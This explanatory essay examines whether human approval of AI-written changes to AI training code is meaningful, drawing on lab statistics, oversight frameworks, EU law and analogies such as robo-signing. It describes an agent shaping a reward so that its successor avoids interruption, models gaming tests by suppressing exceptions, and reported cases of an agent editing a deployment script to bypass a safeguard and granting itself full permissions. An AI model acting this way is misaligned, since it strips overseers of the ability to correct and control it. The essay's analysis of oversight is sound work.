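# Whether humans can meaningfully approve AI-written changes they do not fully understand

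## AI-written changes to AI systems and the people who sign them off

AI companies now use their own models to write much of the code used to build later models. Often a person still has to approve that code before it takes effect. An AI-written change is a modification to an AI system, or to the code, data or rewards used to produce one, that an AI drafted entirely or mostly. The reviewer is the person who examines the change and decides whether to approve it. People disagree about how much that approval is worth when the reviewer does not fully understand the change.

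### From draft to trained model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn an input into an output. A program called the training code feeds examples to the network and adjusts the weights after each batch. People therefore change a model mainly by changing what goes into its training, rather than by setting the weights by hand. A reward model is a model or program that scores the network's outputs during training, which makes outputs that score well more likely. The architecture determines which calculations the network performs, in what order, and how its parts connect.

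Suppose an engineer wants the next model to stop leaving programming tasks half finished. She describes the aim to a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. The agent finds the relevant reward code, rewrites it, runs the tests (small programs that check whether the software still gives the expected results) and fixes whatever fails. It then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the company's shared code. The reviewer sees the test results and a diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Once someone approves the change, it merges into the shared code.

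At that point no model has changed. The new code takes effect when somebody uses it in a training run, which produces a model whose weights carry the change. Undoing the change is then harder than deleting a few lines of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that removing a flaw from a trained model requires retraining, and that the company may not be able to detect the flaw at all.

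Research ideas can go through more stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, watch for bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. The company says its staff still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Human approval can therefore happen at more than one stage, with different information each time. A pull request reviewer can read the change before the resulting model exists, while whoever decides on deployment has the model and its test scores but may never have seen the diff.

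### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. In January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was 70% to 90%. Bodkin and colleagues put the AI-written share of Google's new code at 75% or more, citing a 2026 statement by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and place OpenAI in the same range. Other firms reported much lower shares, at least earlier. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025.

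The share of code lines written by AI does not show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic tried to measure that in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with an index of how much of its research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where no AI takes part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", meaning it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which Anthropic defines, as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".

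By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, and no measured area had reached full autonomy. Bodkin and colleagues write that a person can do everything the definition of "leads" requires of them without understanding the work.

The companies reported all of these numbers themselves, and Anthropic sells the coding agent whose share it reports. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries its own risk. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor the metrics. Even accurate figures would leave a gap in the evidence on oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026),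 in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, observe that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reveal whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as it accelerates.

OpenAI's data suggest that people still actively direct its AI agents. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Yet over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These interventions are some evidence that people were paying attention, but only weak evidence that they understood the work, since a researcher can send an agent back to work merely because the output looks wrong.

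### Corrigibility and the human gate

Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers. Self-modification, where a system alters itself or helps build its replacement, complicates this idea. A corrigible model's successor is not automatically corrigible, because the successor's dispositions come from its own training.

The agent's change to the engineer's reward code might give the new model credit for every finished task and none for a task that a person interrupts. A model trained on this reward could learn to avoid interruption. The agent may have made an honest mistake, or it may have written the change on purpose to protect its successor from human interference, and the diff would look the same. In either case, the problem would be harder to fix after training, because the ordinary remedies for a bad model are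 to correct it or switch it off, and this model would have learnt to avoid both. Anthropic describes a slower version of the danger, in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

Some scientists have proposed requiring human consent before an AI-written change to an AI system takes effect. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. Participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five lines that the scientists thought no AI should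 cross. Under the first, an AI may not copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it applies to an AI that writes a successor's training code, even if that AI never changes its own weights.

The clause requires "explicit" approval, and a click on a button counts as that, but the scientists did not specify what the person who clicks must know. They also asked for human assistance. When Claude "leads" a task, that assistance is only a request at the start and some corrections along the way, so more depends on the approval. Work at AL5, with no human in the loop, would cross the line however the clause is read.

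### Why a reviewer may not understand

The simplest reason reviewers do not fully understand AI-written changes is that there is too much to read. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality, but reviewing every line still means reading eight times as much. The company reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Any one of those fixes may have been simple, but an engineer overseeing 800 of them cannot give each the attention a human author would have given it.

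Human reviewers also see only a small share of the activity in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, although monitoring what agents do is a different task from approving their code. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 of them to humans.

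A change can also be too difficult for a reviewer to follow, however much time they have. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These results do not prove that people cannot understand the faster code, because following a solution is usually easier than finding one, and the size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. But reviewers who could not have written a change themselves cannot use one ordinary check, which is to compare it with what they would have done.

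For now, the difficulty of understanding AI-written changes looks like a smaller problem than their volume. Many of Anthropic's staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code, and the company defines "good" partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They note that researchers who framed the problem of scalable oversight (how to supervise AI whose work people could not judge unaided) had expected the main obstacle to be output that humans could not understand.

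A reviewer can read some changes in a minute and understand every line without knowing what they will do. In the interruption example, the code is an ordinary rule for awarding points, but the habit a network forms after long training under that rule is what matters. Bodkin and colleagues quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), who write that the behaviour of such systems is "neither expressed intentionally by designers in software program code nor legible (yet)" from the code and the weights. More time or more skill at reading code does not help the reviewer, and whoever wrote the change, human or AI, may know no more about its effects.

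Testing a change on a small model first is only a partial safeguard. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents look for ways to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A reviewer who had read all of the agents' code and understood every experiment could still have been wrong about how the method would perform on a full-sized model.

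### What researchers say about reading the code

Some AI researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote two from OpenAI. Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He described human researchers as "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and as increasingly dependent on the models even to perceive the world. The other, who posts under the name roon, says staff have little choice but to ask one instance of Astra, one of OpenAI's most advanced models, to read what another has produced. He says people were still reading the code a generation or so of models earlier.

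Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes employees whose admissions are somewhat different. One had written no code for about five months, but may still have read a great deal of it. Another came closer to describing a loss of understanding, with some days when everything works and the human contribution seems not to matter, and others when everything breaks for obscure reasons and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review, in an interview relayed by Hvylya, "Nobody really edits code all the time anymore." His remark was about editing code and doesn't show that he has stopped reading it.

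These quotations come from only a handful of people. Anthropic presents its quotations as individual views, and Bodkin and colleagues chose theirs to support an argument for more human understanding. We can't use them to estimate the share of changes that go unread, but they do show that at least some researchers at a leading laboratory work this way and are willing to say so.

### Whether approval needs comprehension

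Bodkin and colleagues conclude that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They argue that a company can comply in substance with the Beijing clause only if its people understand what they approve. (Gillian Hadfield, one of the three, took part in the Beijing meeting.) They propose an audit in which staff explain their own work to an outsider without help from AI.

Others think that good evidence about a change can substitute for understanding how it works. Something like this view already guides the Claude Code team, where, according to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Claude handles style, bugs and tests while humans review the parts that need their expertise. The Beijing statement also lends this view some support. Its drafters wanted developers to demonstrate that they will not cross the red lines, using empirical evaluations, quantitative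 guarantees and mathematical proofs, all of which can persuade someone who has not followed every line of code. Human understanding also does not guarantee good code. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review would have caught, before release, roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, even though capable engineers had written that code and presumably understood it.

Requiring reviewers to understand a change is difficult when some of its effects appear only in training. If nobody can predict those effects from the code, a strict version of this requirement would also rule out many changes written by humans. Bodkin and colleagues recognise this, and do not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. Relying on evidence instead raises a different problem, because the AI that wrote the change may also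 produce the evidence. On the Claude Code team, Claude adds tests as well as code, so a reviewer who reads neither relies on Claude for both the change and the evidence that it works.

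## What makes an approval more than a formality

The debate over autonomous weapons produced the best-known standard for judging whether human control is real. In 2013 the British government promised Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Yet a Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensors, and said this could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons control, compared the two positions. Nobody envisaged a weapon that would operate without a person setting some of its mission parameters, so a promise of "human control" ruled out very little.

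Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase it had coined. Operators would need adequate information about the target, the setting and the likely effects. They would have to take a positive action to start the attack and would be accountable for the outcome. In a later paper for a meeting of experts in Geneva, Article 36 (2016) argued that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. The group used "meaningful" to mark a threshold and left states to decide where it should lie.

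Article 36 insisted on human control over individual attacks because it feared that commanders could otherwise treat a long operation as one attack and approve it once, based on its broad expected results, even though some of the strikes inside it were unlawful. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that other people soon dropped the words "individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each strike. Software companies face the same ambiguity, because they can truthfully report human approval whether an engineer approved one pull request, a batch of 800 fixes or an agent's whole plan for a training run.

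### Tracking and tracing

Policymakers adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one. It builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions when their decisions respond to reasons and the way they decide is their own. The paper extends this theory to people who act through machines and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

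Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and would still respond properly if these were different. One example of a system that fails this test is an image classifier that sorted new photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by tracking the wrong property, the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

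Tracing requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who designs, deploys or uses it and who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, there is a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

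The engineer in the earlier example wants the next model to stop leaving programming tasks half finished, because users should get working software. Suppose the agent rewrites the reward model to give credit whenever a program's tests pass, and the new model finishes more tasks in trials. Whether the model tracks her reason depends on what it would do in situations the trials did not include. If it would weaken the tests in order to pass them, it has learnt to get tests passing rather than to produce working software, which is the equivalent of looking for snow. If it would carry on after a user told it to stop, it responds to her wish for finished tasks but not to a reason that matters more.

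This condition does not directly require the reviewer to understand the change. A model could respond to all the right reasons even if nobody understood the code that trained it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want this responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, so somebody needs evidence of how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations and the ability to judge that evidence.

Tracing does depend on someone understanding the change, though not necessarily the reviewer. When a human writes a reward change, the author is the obvious candidate, but an AI-written change may have nobody in that role. As with the programmers and the commanders, the engineer and the reviewer may each rely on the other's understanding. The engineer knows what she asked for and may assume that the reviewer checked how the agent did it, while the reviewer has read the diff and may assume that the engineer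 knows what it will do to the model.

A reviewer's ignorance at the moment of approval does not always excuse the people involved. Philosophers use the example of a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who should check before a flight that the aircraft's automated systems will let them do their duty, and to designers, who should make such a check possible. A manager who sets up code review knowing that no reviewer can do it properly is in a similar position to the driver.

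In the debate over autonomous weapons, Peter Asaro holds that a person must make a decision about each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures may keep sufficient control even if no operator takes part at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control something from a distance, but object that officially requiring a commander to understand a weapon does not give the commander the necessary knowledge. If Roorda is right, a company might reasonably approve a well-tested process for producing changes and let individual pull requests through without approving each one. The same objection would apply, because someone would have to know where that process fails.

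The tracking idea also gives a test for the approval itself. An approval is substantive if the reviewer was able to refuse and probably would have done so had the change been harmful. It is nominal, or a rubber stamp, if the reviewer would have approved either way. Because the test depends on what the reviewer would have done with a different change, a record that someone approved a good change cannot settle which kind of approval it was.

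Meaningful control does not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon to carry out an unlawful attack controls the weapon and is to blame for the attack. In the same way, a company could fully understand that a reward makes its model manipulate users and still approve it.

### Four conditions for the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the individual overseer. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person does this effectively only if four conditions hold.

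- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that colleagues ignore by default.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are, which actions would reduce them and what those actions would lead to.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
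- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Someone with a conflicting interest, or who cannot be bothered, may fail here despite having the other three.

A reviewer who does not understand a reward change may still meet three of these conditions. She can block the merge, she is alert, and she wants to keep dangerous changes out of the model. But she lacks epistemic access, so she has no more reason to block a harmful change than a sound one.

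How badly this damages her oversight depends on what she is missing. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they do not require an overseer to have perfect knowledge as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. If the danger lies in how the reward treats interrupted tasks, she does not need to understand a routine for loading data faster. But a reviewer who doesn't understand part of a change may not be able to tell whether that part is harmless.

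A reviewer could refuse every change she cannot follow. This requires little knowledge beyond an honest sense of her own limits, and it would work well if such changes were rare. But if she could not follow most changes, the rule would stop the company's work. Managers would then have a strong reason to overrule her, and their response would show whether her refusal could actually stop a change.

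Sterz and colleagues also connect effectiveness to blame. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this view, a reviewer who lacked the necessary knowledge is not morally responsible for a harm she let through, even if her name is on the approval. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. Such a person can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

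The two accounts disagree about a reviewer who had the time, training and documents to understand a change but did not read the documents. She may satisfy the knowledge part of tracing, which requires only that she be in a position to understand the change. She does not satisfy the test from Sterz and colleagues, which requires her to actually have the knowledge. Their test is the better guide to whether a harmful change would be stopped, because a reviewer cannot act on information she has not read. The looser wording of tracing has an advantage for assigning blame afterwards, because under the stricter test reviewers could avoid responsibility by not reading.

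### What European law requires of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (text reproduced in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). Providers must enable overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, to interpret its output correctly, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook evidence against it. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

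All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not require overseers to follow the system's inner workings. Sterz and colleagues read the article as requiring them to understand the system's limitations, but not necessarily all its details. The strictest passage covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

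Companies could satisfy many requirements for human oversight on paper. Langer and colleagues imagine a checklist on which an auditor ticks off that the overseer has had training, has been warned about automation bias, and has a stop button. All three could be true of a reviewer who approves everything. The alternative is to test whether overseers detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. Testing costs much more, and results from one setting may not carry over to another, but it measures the overseer's ability to catch errors, which the checklist does not. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

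Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amended *Article 113* sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems classed as high-risk because of their use. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives job screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples, and lists human oversight among the postponed duties. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028.

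Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid this rule by having an employee routinely apply the computer's results without any actual influence on them, because those decisions still count as solely automated. Human oversight must be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

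Neither test clearly applies to an AI company's internal research. The GDPR rule covers decisions about individuals, and a new reward model is not a decision about any particular person. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers AI that a company develops and uses only internally. The Act applies to providers who put a system into service, and the paper examines whether internal use counts. But the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service.

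Even if the Act covers internal use, Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent that writes training code does not resemble the listed uses. Other rules are more relevant. Pistillo notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their most advanced models. These rules address risk at the level of the company or the model, and leave it largely to the company to decide what a reviewer must know before approving a pull request.

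### Robo-signing and the Cigna denials

The "robo-signing" scandal in the United States shows what nominal approval looks like at scale. In many states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must go to court with an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. After the housing crash of 2008, mortgage companies needed huge numbers of these. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document-signing team at GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute during normal working hours. He swore to personal knowledge of the loans but had not checked the files himself. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to pay $25 billion to settle claims by the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

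The other case involved doctors at the health insurer Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) that Cigna's software flagged claims where the treatment did not match a list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

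Cigna's doctors were qualified to judge ordinary medical claims, and Stephan could have compared the figures in a mortgage affidavit with the loan records. Their approvals were nominal because they did not look at the information that would have shown whether a document was correct. A reviewer's ability to understand a change therefore does not prove that the approval is substantive, and companies with far more changes than reviewers have the same incentive to let people sign in bulk.

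A fast approval is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the approval was a formality. A doctor who had tested the matching software on a good sample of claims, and knew how often it was wrong, could have approved a batch in ten seconds with some justification. The doctor would then have been judging the software, and an honest company would say so. But the American rules required a person to consider each case individually, and the signatures suggested that someone had.

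### Four things a reviewer can understand

People may mean different things when they say that a reviewer "understands" a change. She may be able to explain what each instruction in the diff does. She may know what problem the change solves and why the agent solved it this way. She may understand the likely effects, which for a change to a reward model means what the trained model will probably do differently. Or she may understand the evidence, including what the tests measured, who produced them and whether a harmful version of the change would have failed them.

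A reviewer can have one kind of understanding without the others. One reviewer could explain every line of the earlier interruption rule but would not know what the model would learn. Another might be unable to follow the code but know that the new model stopped every time testers interrupted it, across hundreds of varied tasks. If those tests were sound, the second reviewer can judge the danger better than the first.

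| Standard | Who must understand | Design and purpose | Likely effects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over individual attacks | Those who plan and decide on the attack | The aim, and how the technology works | Yes, including unintended ones | Accurate information on the target and setting |
| Tracking and tracing | At least one person in the chain | What the system can do | Yes, or be in a position to | Enough to verify that the system tracks the right reasons |
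| The four conditions | The overseer | As far as the risk requires | Yes, including those of intervening | Useful where it supplies missing knowledge |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The assigned overseer | Capacities and limitations | Enough to notice faults in use | Correct interpretation of the output |
| Data-protection guidance | The person reviewing the decision | Enough to be competent to change it | Not spelled out | All the relevant data |

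None of these standards requires anyone to understand every line. Most of them emphasize understanding the change's effects. For a change to training, the reviewer may have to learn those effects from experiments, and her approval is then only as good as her understanding of them.

### Three jobs of an approval

An approval can filter out bad changes, keep a human able to refuse, and make someone accountable. These functions are affected differently when the approver doesn't understand the change.

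An approval acts as a filter when requiring it makes harmful changes less likely to take effect. This job suffers most directly when the reviewer doesn't understand the changes, since she has to treat harmful and harmless ones differently. Automated tests may catch most of the bad changes before she sees them, in which case the useful measure of her filtering is how many more she catches. If she catches none, her approval adds nothing as a filter, however good the resulting code is.

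Authority to refuse means that the person whose approval a change needs can stop it. This depends more on causal power than on comprehension. A director who doesn't understand the code can still halt a training run because the company has promised regulators to wait, or because she distrusts the pace of the work. This authority is worth protecting even when review catches few bad changes, since a company that can no longer refuse a change cannot act on a warning. But if the reviewer would lose her job for refusing, or if the system merges the change after a day without a reply, refusal is only a pseudo-option of the kind Sterz and colleagues describe.

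Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain the decision and face the consequences. One person need not do all three jobs. Gaube and colleagues describe organisations sharing oversight among operators, specialists, developers and compliance officers, as long as each has clearly assigned responsibilities. A company could use tests and specialists as its filter, give a duty manager the power to halt a run, and hold the head of training accountable for the result. This would be more honest than having one tired reviewer appear to do all three jobs.

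Even a nominal approval records who gave it. Stephan's signatures filtered out nothing, but homeowners' lawyers could see from them whom to question under oath, and his answers helped expose the practice. This accountability was limited, because he could explain only that he had not checked. Professions that rely on signatures usually expect more. A licensed engineer who seals a set of drawings, for example, accepts personal responsibility for them. To be accountable for an AI-written change in that fuller sense, the person who signs must be able to say why approving it was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

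## What a reviewer can learn from reading a change

Reviewers struggled to understand other people's code long before AI began writing it. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 Microsoft developers and testers review code, interviewed them, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the most common reason people gave for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors, such as an overlooked case. The researchers had not asked about understanding, but many interviewees named it as their main difficulty. One senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". Programmers also rated finding defects as the review goal that required the most understanding, far above tidying up code.

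All of this evidence comes from ordinary commercial software. What a careful expert can learn from a diff to an AI system depends heavily on the kind of change, and the diff's length is a poor guide. She may have better grounds for approving thousands of lines of code that speed up training than a one-line change to a reward function.

### Thousands of lines that should change nothing

Suppose an agent rewrites a company's training code to run several times faster. The diff is 4,000 lines long. The agent has merged calculations that used to run separately, divided the work differently among the chips, and stored some numbers with fewer digits.

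An expert who reads the diff can see which parts of training the agent changed and whether it went beyond its task, for example by altering a data filter or loosening a test. She will probably recognise most of the techniques, but she will find it much harder to tell whether the new code is right in every case, because some errors appear only when two chips finish in an unusual order or when an input is unusually long.

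However, the purpose of this change is easy to state. The new code should calculate the same thing as the old code, only faster, so she can run both on the same inputs and compare the results without following every line. Computers round their results as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and she has to decide how large a difference to accept. An error smaller than that could still matter if it shifted the weights in the same direction at every step of a long training run. Training a small model with each version would catch some of these errors, but not those that appear only at full scale.

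Reading is still useful against deliberate sabotage. Code that misbehaves only on one particular input would pass a comparison on ordinary inputs, but a reviewer might notice the odd condition in the diff.

### One readable line in a reward

Now suppose the company is training a coding model. The model earns 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it does not. Users have complained about programs that crash, so an agent proposes a one-line edit that adds 0.2 whenever the program raises no exception. (An exception is the signal a program raises when something goes wrong. A programmer can also write code that catches every exception and ignores it.)

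The model could write honest code, which lets exceptions appear, or code that suppresses them all. The suppressing code passes the tests slightly less often, since some tests check that a program reports an error when it should. With invented but plausible numbers, the average rewards are:

| | Passes the tests | Raises no exception | Reward before the edit | Reward after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
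| Honest code | 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.50 |
| Code that suppresses every exception | 35% | 100% | 0.35 | 0.35 + (1 × 0.2) = 0.55 |

Training favours honest code before the edit and the worse code afterwards, even though the reviewer could read every character of the edit. People might also miss the problem on the monitoring charts if they watch only the reward. As the model switches from honest code to suppression, its average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.55, while the share of programs that pass the tests falls from 40% to 35%.

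A good reviewer might still object, because she can see from the diff that the edit rewards programs that raise no exceptions, and she may know that hiding exceptions is one way to earn that reward. But the diff doesn't show whether a bonus of 0.2 is enough to cause trouble. Suppressing exceptions lowers the model's test reward by 0.05 but earns it the bonus on the half of its programs that would otherwise have raised one. Suppression therefore increases the total reward when half the bonus is more than 0.05, which means any bonus above 0.1. That threshold depends on how the model behaves. If honest code ran without an exception 80% of the time, it would earn 0.56 under the same edit, which is more than code that suppresses exceptions would earn.

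She would also need to know whether the model ever tries suppression during training, since a reward can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs. She would learn more from a short trial run, with the pass rate logged separately from the total reward, than from another hour reading the diff.

Understanding the incentive can also help the reviewer find a better edit. The company could give the bonus only to programs that pass the tests. If passing programs never raise exceptions, honest code would then receive an average reward of 0.48, and code that suppresses exceptions would receive 0.42.

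One programmer in Bacchelli and Bird's survey said that reviewing a small change to unfamiliar code often means reading much more code than the change itself. If the change is to a model's reward, even reading the whole codebase might not be enough, because the reviewer needs facts about the model that aren't in the code.

### When there is no author to ask

Both examples would be hard to review even if a colleague had written them, and AI authorship adds further difficulties. A person who changes unfamiliar code by hand usually has to understand some of it first, or the change will not work. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes this as a control gate built into human programming. An agent's change can pass the automated tests without anyone understanding it, and then the only check that someone understands the change is the reviewer's own sense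 of whether she does.

That sense of understanding can be wrong. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they could explain the workings of everyday devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. Spinellis suggests the same could well be true of algorithms and software designs, although he does not cite a test of this on code reviewers.

He also argues that faulty AI code is unusually convincing. People make mistakes because they are overloaded, misread a specification or stick with an early idea, and a second person who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. A language model produces likely continuations of text, so its mistakes tend to look like correct code. Companies now also train models on whether their code passes tests, which makes this argument less complete and should remove many mistakes. But the mistakes that remain will tend to be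 ones that tests do not catch, which are the ones a human reviewer most needs to find.

Reviewers who are confused by a change often talk to its author. At Microsoft, they went to see the author in person for 20% to 40% of reviews. When an agent wrote the change, the engineer who requested it can explain what she wanted, but she may not know, for example, why the agent set a bonus to 0.2 instead of 0.05. The reviewer can ask the agent, but it will generate a new explanation that may not match what led it to choose 0.2.

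Requests also leave many small decisions to the agent. For example, a request to "make the model's programs crash less" does not specify whether a program that runs forever counts as having crashed, or what to do with one that never starts. Human authors face the same choices, but they may mention the awkward ones to a colleague. An agent can make dozens of them without anyone knowing there was a choice.

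OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives examples of agents making such decisions badly. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools and used an AI monitor to flag misbehaviour by its Astra model. In one task, a user asked for emergency changes to go live directly from an unreviewed code branch. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off approval for its individual actions.

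The monitor flagged only 34 tasks as this serious or worse. A reviewer could object to either decision without special expertise, but she would have to spot the relevant line among all the others.

### How far expertise helps

Bacchelli and Bird found that experience with the code helped a great deal in reviewing human-written changes, at least in the opinion of the people doing the work. In their survey, 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Reviewers working outside their own area took longer, according to 91%, and some interviewees admitted that in such cases they just looked for "obvious bugs". If experience helps as much with AI-written code, then that code is not beyond human judgement.

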